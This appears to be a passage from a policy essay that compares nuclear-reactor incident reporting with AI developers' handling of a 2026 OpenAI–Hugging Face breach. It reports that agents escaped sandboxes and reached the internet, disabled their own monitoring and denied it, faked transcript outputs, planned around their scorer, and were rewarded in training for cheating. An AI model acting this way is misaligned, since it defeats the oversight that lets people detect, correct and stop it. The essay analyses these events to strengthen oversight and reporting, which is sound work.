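| Share with others | Public reports and INPO | Voluntary |
| Score the event | NRC precursor programme | Missing |
| Find the cause before restarting | Required after an unplanned scram | Voluntary |
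| Order a shutdown | NRC | No clear authority over internal testing |
| Check the repair | NRC inspectors | Voluntary |

**Records.** OpenAI had detailed transcripts of its agents' actions and written reasoning, far more than investigators had after most nuclear events. But the agents could tamper with some of these records, which is a new difficulty. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained deliberately faked outputs. All were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no successful changes to the master copies. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The TEPCO scandal came out partly because General Electric held a second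 set of inspection reports. AI developers likewise need a second copy of their logs, stored where their agents cannot access it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. New York's law will allow 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" but defines these incidents by their harm, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure.

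The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it is debatable whether these laws covered it. The first escape to the internet, in May, almost certainly fell outside them. An American nuclear plant must report auxiliary feedwater valves that somebody left shut, even if the reactor never needed the water, because part of its protection was missing. A similar rule for AI would require a report whenever an agent left its sandbox or disabled its monitoring. OpenAI would have had to report the first escape in late May, about six weeks before the breach.

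The earliest breach that Anthropic disclosed happened in April, before the first message between OpenAI's agents. If Anthropic had recognised it then and told other developers, OpenAI might have taken its own first signs more seriously. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement for sharing information about threats, but it is voluntary. OpenAI's public report on the breach is the closest thing to a licensee event report. It contains a good deal about causes, but Forlini notes that it omits the exact instructions given to the agents. After Three Mile Island, investigators learned a lot by comparing what operators did with what their procedures required.

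**Scoring.** Suppose, purely for illustration, that three more safeguards had to fail before an AI incident became a disaster, each with a probability of 0.1. By the NRC's method, the score would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

which would make it a significant precursor. But an agent skilled enough to defeat one safeguard may well defeat the next. If the probability is 0.5 for each, the score is 0.125, or 125 times higher, and nobody has the data to choose between the two. Developers could still rank incidents by which protections failed and for how long. For example, 55 days passed between the first unintended internet access and the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents.

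**Recognising the cause.** OpenAI's restart in July resembles the one at Salem in 1983. OpenAI's staff repaired the problems they could see and resumed testing, and within days the agents had found new ways around the restrictions. The leaders handling the July outage did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. Rebuilding the file service also could not fix the part of the cause that lay in training, where agents had sometimes received rewards for getting around broken tools or copying an answer.

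OpenAI's staff could have halted the test on 27 June. Under a new company rule, people who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is an improvement because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas at Davis-Besse the burden had shifted to the people who wanted to stop.

Outsiders had much weaker tools. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California's suit, which came nearly four months after OpenAI admitted responsibility, asks a court to order changes. A bill in Congress would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, but that ability is of limited use unless someone independent can order a shutdown. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but the model mainly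 responsible for the breach was never on sale. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues that decisions with such public consequences should not depend on voluntary standards.

**Checking the repair.** California's complaint describes the 20 September escape as a failure of the new defences. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is true, and the alert was among the most severe, OpenAI took four times as long as the 30-minute limit it had announced less than a month earlier.

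OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded its planned repairs from their investigation. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent inquiries that would also establish whether a developer's fixes address the root causes, and says these inquiries could take weeks or months. In November OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). This is much more access than outsiders had in August, and it supports OpenAI's commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House. But at Millstone the NRC had to approve both the outside firm and its audit plan, whereas no regulator backs OpenAI's evaluators.

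### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

The first difference is that the nuclear end state, core damage, has a physical definition, and engineers know most of the ways to reach it because fuel, water and pumps behave predictably. An AI catastrophe could be a cyberattack, a pathogen or the permanent loss of human control, and experts disagree about how likely each one is. A single probability for all of them would be far less precise than it looked.

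Reactors also last for decades, so knowing about a fault found at one plant can still help operators of other plants with the same design twenty years later. AI developers replace their leading models within months, which makes long-run accident rates almost useless for AI. This turnover matters less when an incident has a cause that outlasts any one model, such as training that rewards cheating or a sandbox with a shared file service. Investigators should therefore look for faults in how a company trains and tests its models, not only in the model that misbehaved.

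The third difference, which partly favours AI, is that a developer can put copies of a model through the same situation thousands of times, while nobody can rerun the accident at Three Mile Island with the same crew. By the formula used earlier for scrams, 30,000 runs without an escape would rule out, with 95% confidence, an escape rate above 1 in 10,000. Reactors would have to run for centuries to establish the same limit for core damage.

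However, the result applies only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. A relief valve can't detect a test, whereas OpenAI's agents read about their scorer and planned around it. The hundredfold effect of the standard ChatGPT setup also shows that a clean record under one set of conditions may be weak evidence of how a model will behave under another.

The nuclear lessons that apply best to AI do not require estimating a probability. One is to guard against common-cause failure, which probably matters even more for AI than for pumps. Nearly all the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from copies of one model, so a weakness in that model could appear in hundreds of agents at once. A monitor that was another copy could share the weakness, just as Salem's two identical trip breakers could fail for the same reason. Developers can also require a review before restarting a test,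 name the person who must respond to a warning, and have someone outside the team confirm that a repair works.

### Counting small harms and missing the large one

The most serious objection to copying the nuclear system is that incident reports might direct attention to the wrong danger. Developers could spend their time on dozens of minor escapes while a much worse threat produced no incidents. Fukushima Daiichi had no damaging tsunami to report before 2011. The problem could be worse with AI, because a model capable of causing a catastrophe might also be capable of hiding its earlier attempts, and the number of reported incidents would then fall as the danger grew.

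This means a falling count shouldn't be treated as proof of safety, but reports are still worth collecting. OpenAI had clear signs for six weeks before the breach and missed them because nobody put them together. Studying such signs is also fairly cheap. At the NRC's rough cost of $33,000 per potential precursor, analysing 80 incidents would cost about $2.6 million, or $26 million if each analysis cost ten times as much.

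Analysts are less likely to miss the large danger if they ask, as Dunn did about Davis-Besse, what the same mistake would do at full power. For the Hugging Face breach, they would ask what a more capable model would have done with the same access, or what these agents would have done inside a power company. Some dangers will still give no such warning, and for those a developer has to act on forecasts and tests of what its models can do.
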